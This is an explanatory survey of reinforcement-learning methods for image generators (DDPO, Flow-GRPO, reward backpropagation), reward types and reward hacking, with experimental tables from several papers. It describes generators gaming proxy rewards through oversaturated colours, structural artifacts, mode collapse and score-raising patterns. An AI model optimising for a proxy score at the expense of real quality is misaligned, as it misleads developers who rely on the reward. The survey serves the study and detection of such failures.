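# Reward design for reinforcement learning of image generators: training stability and resistance to reward hacking

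## How is an image generator trained with a reward?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a working text-to-image generator so that its images score higher on a chosen measure. The generator, called the *policy*, generates several images for a prompt. A program called the *reward model* scores each image, and the training algorithm changes the generator's weights to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward design means choosing what the reward model measures.

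Developers want training to progress steadily and higher rewards to mean better images. A single score for the whole image tends to give steady progress, but a generator can learn to raise it without improving its images. A score that checks for local defects or specific requirements is harder to exploit but can make training erratic. Researchers have proposed many fixes, including staged rewards, combined rewards, and limits on how much each update can change the policy.

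Ordinary training only teaches a generator to imitate captioned images. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out that this objective often diverges from what people consider good, from the meaning of the prompt and from physical plausibility. Ordinary training also cannot achieve some goals, such as making small files on request. People rarely caption a picture with its file size, so a prompt cannot reliably produce a small file, which is why Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) chose file size as a test case in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*.

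In 2023, Jiazheng Xu and colleagues presented *ImageReward*, which they describe as the first general-purpose model of human preferences for text-to-image generation. The same year, Black and colleagues introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which needs only a number from the reward model. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT, which instead sends gradients back through the reward model. In 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues, in *DanceGRPO*, adapted GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm from the training of language models, and both groups claim to have been first. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of work since the middle of 2025.

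### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During its original training, the developers take an image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \gamma_t \epsilon,$$

where the weights $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_t$ run from almost all image to almost all noise as $t$ grows. A neural network sees the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again, with the prompt $c$ as a further input each time. Each application is a *denoising step*; Black and colleagues used 50 of them. In the usual samplers a step also involves chance. The network computes a mean, and the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around it:

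$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\sigma_t$ for the amount of randomness at that step. Because of this randomness, two runs from the same starting noise can produce different images.

Flow matching, the method behind newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, draws a straight line between an image and noise. A point on the line is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image, $x_1$ is the noise and $t$ is between 0 and 1. The velocity along the line is $v = x_1 - x_0$, and the network learns to predict it from the point alone. Generation starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$. This amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting noise determines the image.

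Xue and colleagues show that, after rescaling, the two families compute the next image in the same way, by adding the network's output times the step size to the current image. For reinforcement learning, the important difference is whether the steps include randomness.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Policy-gradient algorithms, the kind of reinforcement learning discussed here, make good outputs more probable, which requires computing how probable each output was. Nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model generates a particular finished image, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every path of denoising steps that could have led to it.

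Black and colleagues got around this by treating each denoising step as a decision of its own, building on earlier work by Fan and Lee. In the language of reinforcement learning the process becomes a Markov decision process, with these parts:

- The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image, $(c, t, x_t)$.
- The action is the next image, $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy is the probability of that step, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$.
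- The reward is $r(x_0, c)$ after the last step and zero before it.

Every single step is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its probability is exact and cheap to compute. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the resulting gradient in compact form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

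The model generates an image, the image is scored, and training raises the probability of every step that led to it, in proportion to the score. The reward is used only as a multiplier, so it can come from a neural network, a file-size counter or a human rater.

Unlike DDPO, an older method called reward-weighted regression treats the whole image as one action and gives high-scoring images more weight in ordinary training, so it has to rely on an approximate likelihood. Black and colleagues compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using rewards for small files, large files and aesthetic score. DDPO reached higher rewards on all three for the same number of calls to the reward model.

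Almost everything built on this set-up shares one weakness. The image is scored only at the end, and the standard methods give every step the same credit. Liu, He and Li observe that early steps settle the layout of a picture and late ones refine its details. If a picture has a good composition but a mangled hand, the steps that set the composition still get the same credit as those that refined the hand.

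### Why flow models need added randomness

Flow models do not fit this scheme without changes, because their sampler uses no randomness after the initial noise. Liu and colleagues identify two resulting problems. First, the algorithm needs the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation for a deterministic process. Second, reinforcement learning works by trying different things, and a sampler with no variation along the way leaves little to compare.

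Their solution is to replace the ODE by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a process with fresh noise at every moment, chosen so that the spread of images at each time stays the same as before. For a step of length $\Delta t$ towards the image, the update becomes

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon.$$

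Without the terms in $\sigma_t$, the formula is the old deterministic step. The last term adds fresh noise, and the middle term compensates by removing a little more of the noise the sampler estimates is already there. This follows from the definitions of $x_t$ and $v$, which make $x_t + (1-t)v$ equal to $x_1$, the noise. With 40 steps, images from this sampler and the deterministic one look the same. Each step is now Gaussian, as in a diffusion model, so the decision process applies.

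The amount of noise to add has to be tuned. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and varied $a$ on a task of writing text into images. At $a = 0.1$, the reward rose slowly because there was too little exploration. It rose faster as $a$ increased to 0.7, but raising $a$ to 1.0 gave no further improvement. At much higher values, the images degraded so much that the reward fell to zero and training failed.

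Training can also use low-quality images. Cutting the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10 when generating training images left visible artefacts, such as drifting colours and blurred detail, but made training more than four times faster with no loss in final reward. The algorithm only needs to distinguish better images from worse ones within a batch, and rough images are evidently good enough for that. The finished model goes back to 40 steps.

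### The GRPO update

A raw score is hard to use. A reward of 0.7 may be excellent for "a dolphin riding a bike" and poor for "a cat". Some algorithms train a second network to predict what score to expect; DDPO kept a running average for each prompt. GRPO draws a group of $G$ images for the same prompt (24 in Flow-GRPO) and lets the group set the standard. The *advantage* of image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

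Subtracting the mean makes the advantage positive for images that score above their group's mean and negative for those below it. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale. For example, four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508 give the same advantages, although the images are nearly tied and the differences may be only error in the reward model.

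The policy then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{t,i}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{t,i}, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right].$$

The two sums average over the images in the group and over the $T$ denoising steps of each. The ratio $\rho_{t,i}$ is the probability of a step under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the images. It starts at 1 and changes with the weights. Multiplying it by $A_i$ favors updates that make the steps of good images more likely and those of bad images less likely.

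Clipping keeps any one batch from moving the policy too far. Once a step of a good image has become more likely by the factor $1+\delta$, the clipped term is flat, so raising the probability further gains nothing. For a bad image, the same happens at $1-\delta$. Taking the minimum selects the less favourable of the two values, which preserves the gradient where an update has gone the wrong way. DDPO also used clipping, and Black and colleagues had to set the range at 0.0001, which is tiny by the standards of other reinforcement learning. The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model and has weight $\beta$. Liu and colleagues keep it, while Xue and colleagues omit it by default.

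Xue and colleagues argue that GRPO was needed because DDPO and its contemporary DPOK become unstable beyond small prompt sets (for example, fewer than 100 prompts), though Black and colleagues trained DDPO on 398. DanceGRPO always trains on far more, with over 10,000 prompts. In Xue and colleagues' direct comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the preference model HPS-v2.1 as the reward, GRPO raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297.

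### Gradients through the reward model

Policy gradient methods use only the reward scores, such as the fact that image 7 scored higher than image 12. If the reward model is a neural network, we can also compute how the score would change if each pixel of image 7 changed slightly. Direct backpropagation passes this gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights, so the generator learns from which changes to an image would raise its score.

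On 45 prompts naming common animals, Clark and colleagues raised the score of an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. They also found that following the gradient through all 50 steps can make it explode, and that following it through only the last step used computation most efficiently. ReFL, the method published with ImageReward, takes a related shortcut. It stops at a random late step, uses the network to predict the finished image from there, and scores the prediction.

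It is less clear whether the direct route also gives better final results. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that it does in many cases. In the comparison by Xue and colleagues, ReFL scored 0.357 on HPS-v2.1, slightly below GRPO's 0.365, but they invented the winning method. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) extends the direct route to the newer generators.

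The harder limit is that the reward has to be differentiable. A count of giraffes, for example, jumps from four to five, so it has no useful gradient with respect to the pixels. Many of the detailed rewards have this problem, which helps explain why GRPO has become so popular for them.

Neither route corrects a bad reward. Clark and colleagues found that their animal pictures improved at first and then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring image. They attribute the collapse to deficiencies in the reward and suggest that a fast optimiser is useful for finding such deficiencies.

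### Where the score comes from

Four kinds of reward recur in this literature.

A *preference reward* is trained on people's choices between images. ImageReward was trained on 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators, and PickScore and HPSv2 are later models of the same type. PickScore is an *overall reward* (papers also say "global") because it returns one number that combines fidelity to the prompt with visual quality, without showing where or why an image falls short.

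A *verifiable reward* comes from a check that a program can run. GenEval, a benchmark of prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", uses an object detector to find the objects and their colours and positions. Liu and colleagues turned its counting test into the reward $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects the prompt asks for and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number in the image, so five giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For text in images, they count the letter edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text, so "HELO" instead of "HELLO", one edit in five letters, earns 0.8.

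An *image quality assessment (IQA) model* predicts how good an image looks to people. For example, DeQA is a multimodal language model that rates how much distortions, damaged texture and other low-level flaws degrade an image. DeQA can serve as a reward, but Flow-GRPO uses it only as a separate check on image quality.

A *rubric reward* comes from a list of explicit questions about the image, usually answered by a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. In an early version with a single question, Black and colleagues asked the model LLaVA what was happening in the image and scored how well its answer matched the prompt. They also proposed having a language model write the questions for each prompt and judge the answers.

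Rubrics and programmatic checks can supply a *detailed reward*, one that responds to local defects, separate criteria or separate denoising steps (many papers call it "fine-grained" or "dense"). A detailed reward can still be incomplete. For example, the giraffe counter scores number exactly, but it gives full marks to four badly smeared giraffes as long as the detector still recognises them.

### Hacking and instability are different failures

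Each of these scores is a *proxy reward*, which training maximises in place of the true quality that nobody can specify. *Reward hacking* is a rise in the proxy while true quality stagnates or falls; some papers call it over-optimisation. *Training stability* means steady progress without oscillation, divergence or sudden collapse. Authors sometimes conflate reward hacking with instability, but Flow-GRPO provides the best evidence for distinguishing them.

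Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward and raised its accuracy from 63% to 95%, above the 84% of GPT-4o. The score for placing objects correctly went from 0.24 to 0.99. They state that very little reward hacking occurred. Since the benchmark's own scoring pipeline supplied the reward, the 95% is itself a proxy score, so the claim has to rest on other measurements. There are some. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the score for spatial relations in the image plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the one for number from 0.59 to 0.68, while texture slipped slightly. The model had learned something real about arranging objects. The authors also tracked image quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts outside the training task, and ran the same training without the KL penalty:

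| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval (the reward) | DeQA (image quality) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |

With the penalty, the claim of little hacking holds up fairly well, although all three quality measures are learned models and the paper acknowledges occasional hacking on certain prompts. Without the penalty (bottom row), the model reached the same 0.95 in less training time, but its images became much worse. This was reward hacking without any breakdown of training, and the reward alone would not have revealed it.

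In the same experiments, training also failed in a way that did not involve reward hacking. When the sampler added far too much noise, the reward dropped to zero and training failed.

Reward hacking and unstable training can also occur together. Black and colleagues started each image from its own random noise. When Xue and colleagues did the same for several videos generated from one prompt, they saw both problems. They now start all samples for the same prompt from the same noise.

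## How do image generators exploit a single overall score?

A reward model turns hundreds of thousands of pixels into one number, so many different images get the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking largely to this compression combined with strong optimisation. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better image. As training goes on, the generator produces images unlike those the reward model learned from, and the score becomes unreliable.

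Some errors in a reward favour changes that don't improve the image. If vivid colours happened to go with good images in the reward model's training data, the generator may be able to raise its score just by making colours more vivid. Other errors fail to penalise flaws. If the score stays the same when a hand has six fingers, nothing in training discourages six-fingered hands.

An image generator can lose variety even when the score is accurate, because training maximises the average reward, which is highest when the generator always produces the top-scoring image for each prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore describe mode collapse, the loss of variety in a generator's output, as a tendency of the objective itself.

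### What each reward did to one generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator separately on four rewards and compared the results. The generator was Janus-Pro-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, and does no denoising. Training ran for three passes through the prompts, or about 3,000 steps, with these rewards:

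- HPS, a preference reward.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt are present and in the right place.
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPS and the detector together.

They tracked every run on eight metrics, including several that no run trained on. These included the aesthetic score, PickScore, DeQA, VQAScore (which measures how well the image fits the prompt) and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores both fit and quality.

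Training on the detector or on ORM steadily raised the score used for training, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. The PickScore result is the strongest evidence against HPS, because PickScore is also based on human choices between images. If the HPS run had made images that people generally like better, PickScore should have risen too.

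The images changed in ways that fit these numbers. The HPS-trained model produced striking, often oversaturated colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, but it put objects where the prompt asked less reliably. The models trained on the detector or ORM produced bare scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the images remained oversaturated, which Hong and colleagues attribute to HPS still dominating the reward.

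The HPS run's metrics also began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plot only the steps up to that point. An overall score therefore does not guarantee stable training, even though stability is the usual argument for using one.

Falling scores on other metrics are weaker evidence of hacking than they look. For the prompt "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", a plain background is correct, and a lower aesthetic score may be an acceptable trade-off for putting the cup in the right place. Each published curve also covers only one category of prompt. On the poster by Hong and colleagues, for example, the HPS curve is labelled for prompts about objects and the DeQA curve for prompts about spatial relations. The curves do not show the average effect over all prompts, although a repeat with the larger Janus-Pro-7B showed similar trends.

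### The same patterns in other generators

Researchers report similar results in diffusion models. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Verifiable rewards usually did more damage. Backgrounds disappeared or became simpler, and the same structures recurred. This could happen very early in training. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports another problem, in which the generator exaggerates local patterns until they take over the picture.

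*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preference mode collapse" for a generator that converges on a narrow set of high-scoring images, such as images that all share one style or are all overexposed. Each image may look fine by itself, and the problem only becomes clear when someone looks at many of them together.

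The survey by Wang and colleagues collects more cases, many of which show what the reward failed to measure. Generators rewarded for rendering text have produced huge text overlays that ruin the scene. In 3D generation, a reward model that scores 2D views can give a high score to an object with a front face on several sides. Other generators have produced fine grid patterns, lopsided faces, blank images and motionless video clips.

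### Damage that the rewards miss

Hong and colleagues found that, under all four of their rewards, the generated images often contained *structural artifacts*, meaning objects with the wrong shape or parts. Examples included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether reward models detect such damage, they assembled 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and human judgement had marked one as free of artifacts and the other as damaged. A reward model earned 1 point for rating the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for rating the damaged image higher. Its accuracy is the average over all pairs, so guessing would give about 0.5.

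| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

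Guessing would favour the clean image in about 101 pairs, and chance could easily move that figure by 14 in either direction. HPS and DeQA fall within this range, so there is no sign that they detect structural artifacts. MANIQA (an IQA model) and the aesthetic score do worse than guessing, so training on either could encourage damage.

DeQA's result also affects how to interpret the Flow-GRPO experiments, which used DeQA to check image quality. A sharp, clean picture of a bent racket may have none of the low-level flaws that DeQA measures. A steady DeQA score is therefore good evidence that training hasn't added blur or noise, but poor evidence that it hasn't added extra fingers.

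The object detector, by contrast, usually missed the damage. It gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. In the other 59, it scored the clean image higher 46 times and the damaged image higher 13 times. For one prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, the detector gave both images 0.4 and ORM gave both 1.0, while HPS rated the damaged image slightly higher, at 0.336 against 0.329.

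Under GRPO, two images in the same group with equal scores get equal advantages, so the update reinforces an image with a smeared racket as strongly as one with a clean racket.

These experiments give good evidence that common rewards leave structural artifacts in place, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning on those rewards adds to them. Janus-Pro-1B was already a weak generator before training, and for the 7B model Hong and colleagues claim only that none of the rewards effectively reduced artifacts. They also measured faithfulness, or how well an image agrees with reality, on the EvalAlign benchmark. The 1B model scored 0.764 before training, 0.757 after training on HPS, 0.783 after training on the detector and 0.756 after training on ORM, so the changes were small and went in both directions.

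### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is an extra reward that looks only for artifacts. *ArtifactReward* shows the image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model, and asks whether it contains artifacts. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no":

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

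If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the image scores 0.75. Using probabilities instead of the answer gives a graded score, which helps explain why ArtifactReward produced only two ties.

The vision-language model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. Hong and colleagues started from a short question about unrealistic artifacts and improved it automatically, using about 200 labelled images:

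1. The current question goes to the vision-language model with every labelled image, and the procedure collects the wrong answers.
2. A language model looks at samples of these mistakes and suggests what is wrong with the question.
3. It then writes new versions of the question.
4. The procedure keeps the versions that give the correct labels the highest log-likelihood, and repeats the cycle.

The resulting question instructs the model to look for irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors and other anomalies, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. It does not specifically mention extra limbs or malformed objects.

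The accuracy of 0.80 on the image pairs may be inflated, because neither the paper nor its supplement says that the images used to tune the question were separate from the 202 test pairs. Both sets are small collections of generated images with human labels, so they may overlap. Any inflation is probably modest, because one short question cannot be fitted to hundreds of individual images, but choosing the best of many versions still favours those that happen to suit the tuning set. The comparison also omits the original question, so it does not show how much the tuning helped.

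The benchmark results avoid the problem of overlap because they come from new images made by the trained generators. WISE prompts often require outside knowledge, such as the fact that mooncakes are the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table gives two of these scores before and after adding ArtifactReward. The 7B figures come from the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. T2I-R1 is an existing method whose reward combines HPS, the detector, ORM and a model that answers questions about the image.

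| Original reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.60 |

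Realism rose in every case. The aesthetic score fell by 0.05 to 0.09 when HPS was part of the reward, and otherwise rose or barely changed. This supports Hong and colleagues' explanation that ArtifactReward removed some of the exaggerated colour that HPS encourages.

Training on HPS alone raised Janus-Pro-1B's realism score from 0.36, before any reinforcement learning, to 0.45. GPT-4o also rated the HPS-trained model higher than the original for consistency and aesthetic quality. If these ratings are right, the smaller model had flaws but had become better overall. The 7B model fits the definition of reward hacking more closely, because training on HPS alone lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and its overall WISE score from 0.469 to 0.451. A stronger generator probably runs out of real improvements sooner.

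Results were weaker on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, where most gains were small. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector slightly lowered the 7B model's perception score, from 0.462 to 0.456. Gains were larger on EvalAlign, where faithfulness rose from 0.854 to 1.068 for the 7B model trained on HPS.

All of these scores come from AI judges, and Hong and colleagues did not have people rate the trained models. ArtifactReward is also a proxy. Wang and colleagues point out that a generator keeps changing during training while a fixed reward model does not, so the generator can learn to exploit the reward model's errors over time. A fixed vision-language model with a fixed question has the same weakness.

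### How researchers detect reward hacking

According to Liu, He and Li, when a model hacks its reward, the reward typically keeps rising late in training while the images develop artifacts and oversaturated colours. Detecting this requires a measurement separate from the reward.

#### Metrics that training did not use

The easiest check is to score the images with other automatic metrics, which researchers can do at every stage of training. This can work very well. For example, the damage in the Flow-GRPO run without a KL penalty was visible in its DeQA scores.

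The check fails when the second metric shares the reward's weaknesses. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, the aesthetic score rose along with HPS, so a team watching only the aesthetic score would have seen an improvement. PickScore or the detector would have revealed the problem. Several metrics can also miss the same damage, as HPS and DeQA did in the test with image pairs.

Loss of variety is even harder to measure. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) found that no existing automatic measure of diversity had been thoroughly evaluated, and that most earlier studies had not compared their measures with human judgements.

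#### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer questions about an image that no existing metric covers, but many of these models are poor at noticing artifacts. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) tested several, including GPT-4o, on seven types of artifact. The models did no better than guessing on most types, with damaged symbols the exception. WISE also uses GPT-4o as its judge, so ArtifactReward's large gains in realism may come more from natural colour and lighting than from correctly formed objects.

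*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 vision-language models on generated images with one obvious artifact and on matching real photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99% of the generated images but also claimed artifacts in about half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 raised no false alarms on the photographs, but GPT-5.4 flagged only 5% of the generated images and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 48%. Three human raters answered almost every question correctly, although the test favoured them because it kept only images with artifacts that people could easily see. The models date from June 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

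A model can correctly say that an image contains an artifact but base that answer on the wrong evidence. Zhang and colleagues also asked where the artifact was and what was wrong with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 20 models, answered every question correctly for only 53% of the damaged images. In one picture of a man holding a banana, several models reported an artifact, but most pointed to the wrong place.

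Despite these figures, a weak judge may still be useful for comparing images. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a newer relative of the model behind ArtifactReward, flagged fewer than 1% of the damaged images. But a model that almost always answers "no" may still give "no" a lower probability when the image contains an artifact, and ArtifactReward relies on that difference. Checking a finished generator also requires a threshold that separates damaged images from clean ones.

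Judges can also favour one method over another. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which had trained on the GenEval object detector, with the original model. The trained model got one attempt at each prompt, while the original got 16, from which a vision-language model picked the best image.

On 398 new prompts, human labellers found the trained model's image correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points. An automatic judge based on a different object detector measured a gap almost twice as large, and one based on a vision-language model measured no gap. Bhatnagar found that the detector missed more of the original model's correct images than of the trained model's, while the vision-language judge accepted too many of the picker's mistakes. Both judges were different models from the reward and the picker,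 but each resembled one of them closely enough to distort the comparison.

#### People

In that study, people also confirmed that much of what the model had learned was real. When prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a single image from the trained model was correct for 92% of them, while people found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52%. This agrees with Flow-GRPO's gains in spatial relations on T2I-CompBench++.

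Human labels can be very consistent when the question is clear. Two of Bhatnagar's labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images, and another pair on 93 of 100. But the study needed 6,371 labels from three people to answer a fairly narrow question, so this kind of check is impractical at every stage of training. Large companies can afford more labels. Liu, He and Li report that the developers of DDRL, a method that anchors training to real data, collected 10,000 human evaluations.

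What human raters are asked also limits the flaws they can find. Bhatnagar's labellers judged whether an image was correct for its prompt, and an image with garish colours can pass that test. A rater who sees one image at a time cannot notice that a generator has started using the same style for everything. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* addresses this with a separate procedure for collecting human judgements of variety.

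## Does a reward that locates local defects resist exploitation?

If an overall score misses a kind of damage, one remedy is a reward model that finds the damage and lowers the score accordingly. *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model. Training on it resisted reward hacking but became unstable, while training on an ordinary quality score went smoothly but led to hacking. The paper calls this a dilemma between stability and robustness, and it is the most direct statement of the conflict so far.

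The task is super-resolution, restoring detail to a low-resolution photograph. Every experiment makes the photograph four times as wide and four times as high, so the generator must produce 16 pixels for each pixel it receives. Many different sharp images would shrink to the same low-resolution one, so the generators, which build on text-to-image diffusion models, add detail that looks plausible.

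### Why quality scores miss small defects

A developer can measure how far a restored photograph departs from the sharp original, but real low-resolution photographs usually come without an original. Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefReward-SR* that such measures also penalise sensible detail that is slightly out of place. IQA models that score only the output avoid both problems, but according to Song and colleagues, a generator can raise its score by adding sharp detail that was never in the scene, or even by changing who the subject is.

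Song and colleagues observe that different restorations of one photograph usually share the same overall structure and differ in local details, which a score for the whole image tends to overlook. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OARS*, say that most of these IQA models were trained on natural photographs and generic synthetic damage, so they are not sensitive enough to tell generated restorations apart. *Q-Probe* (2026) makes a similar criticism of IQA models that rely on a view of the whole image. Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration*, collected 30,886 human preferences between restored images and found that existing IQA scores often conflicted with them.

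Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, compared the scores of an IQA model called MUSIQ with human judgments. On pairs of restored images, MUSIQ agreed with the majority of people 83% of the time. They also tested it on 1,270 sets of images in which people had marked at least one enhanced version as worse than the original. In 95% of these sets, MUSIQ rated a worse version above one that people found no different from the original. They suggest that the worse versions may still look sharp and clean, or that their flaws are hard to recognise without the original for comparison.

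They also trained a super-resolution network directly on MUSIQ's score. The network learned to cover its images with regular patterns that raised the score, much as an adversarial attack slightly alters an image to mislead a classifier. The patterns disappeared when they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) on the same reward. It may therefore be possible to prevent this kind of hacking without a better reward.

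### How the defect map enters the score

FinPercep-RM extends CLIP-IQA, an IQA model that uses the image-and-text network CLIP. The supplement to the conference version, *FinPercep-RM* (2026), gives the details:

1. An *encoder*, taken from CLIP-IQA, turns the image into grids of features. The model keeps the grids from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, since earlier layers hold more about texture and later ones more about content.
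2. A *decoder* enlarges and combines these grids into a defect map $M$, which has the same resolution as the image. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a likelier or more severe defect.
3. The model shrinks the map to the size of the deepest feature grid $f_N$, multiplies the two element by element, and passes the result to a small network that outputs the score:

$$S = \text{MLP}\big(f_N \odot \text{interpolate}(M)\big).$$

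Suppose the map is 0.9 over a smeared eye and 0.1 everywhere else. The encoder's features for the eye keep 90% of their strength and those for the rest of the picture keep 10%, so the score depends mainly on the eye's features.

Because the formula multiplies the features by the map, a map that was zero everywhere would erase all the features, and every such image would get the same score. In practice the map never reaches exactly zero, and the scoring network can learn to associate weak features with clean images. But the score now relies heavily on the map, so if the decoder misses a defect, the multiplication also suppresses the features that might have revealed it.

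Liu, Fan and colleagues compared this design with a simpler reward, a weighted sum of an overall score and one minus the highest value in the map. They trained the generator DiT4SR with each reward and tested it on RealLQ250, a set of real low-quality photographs. It had a MUSIQ score of 72.3 with the simpler reward and 73.5 with the full design.

The generator appears to receive only a single reward per image, since the formulas in the supplement use one for each of three training algorithms. The gradients still carry information about location with ReFL, the paper's main algorithm, but not with GRPO or DPO (direct preference optimisation). DPO trains on pairs of images and uses the score only to decide which image counts as better.

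Even an ordinary overall score gives ReFL some information about location, through the score's gradient. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) uses the same kind of gradient to improve GRPO, by estimating which parts of an image contributed to the reward.

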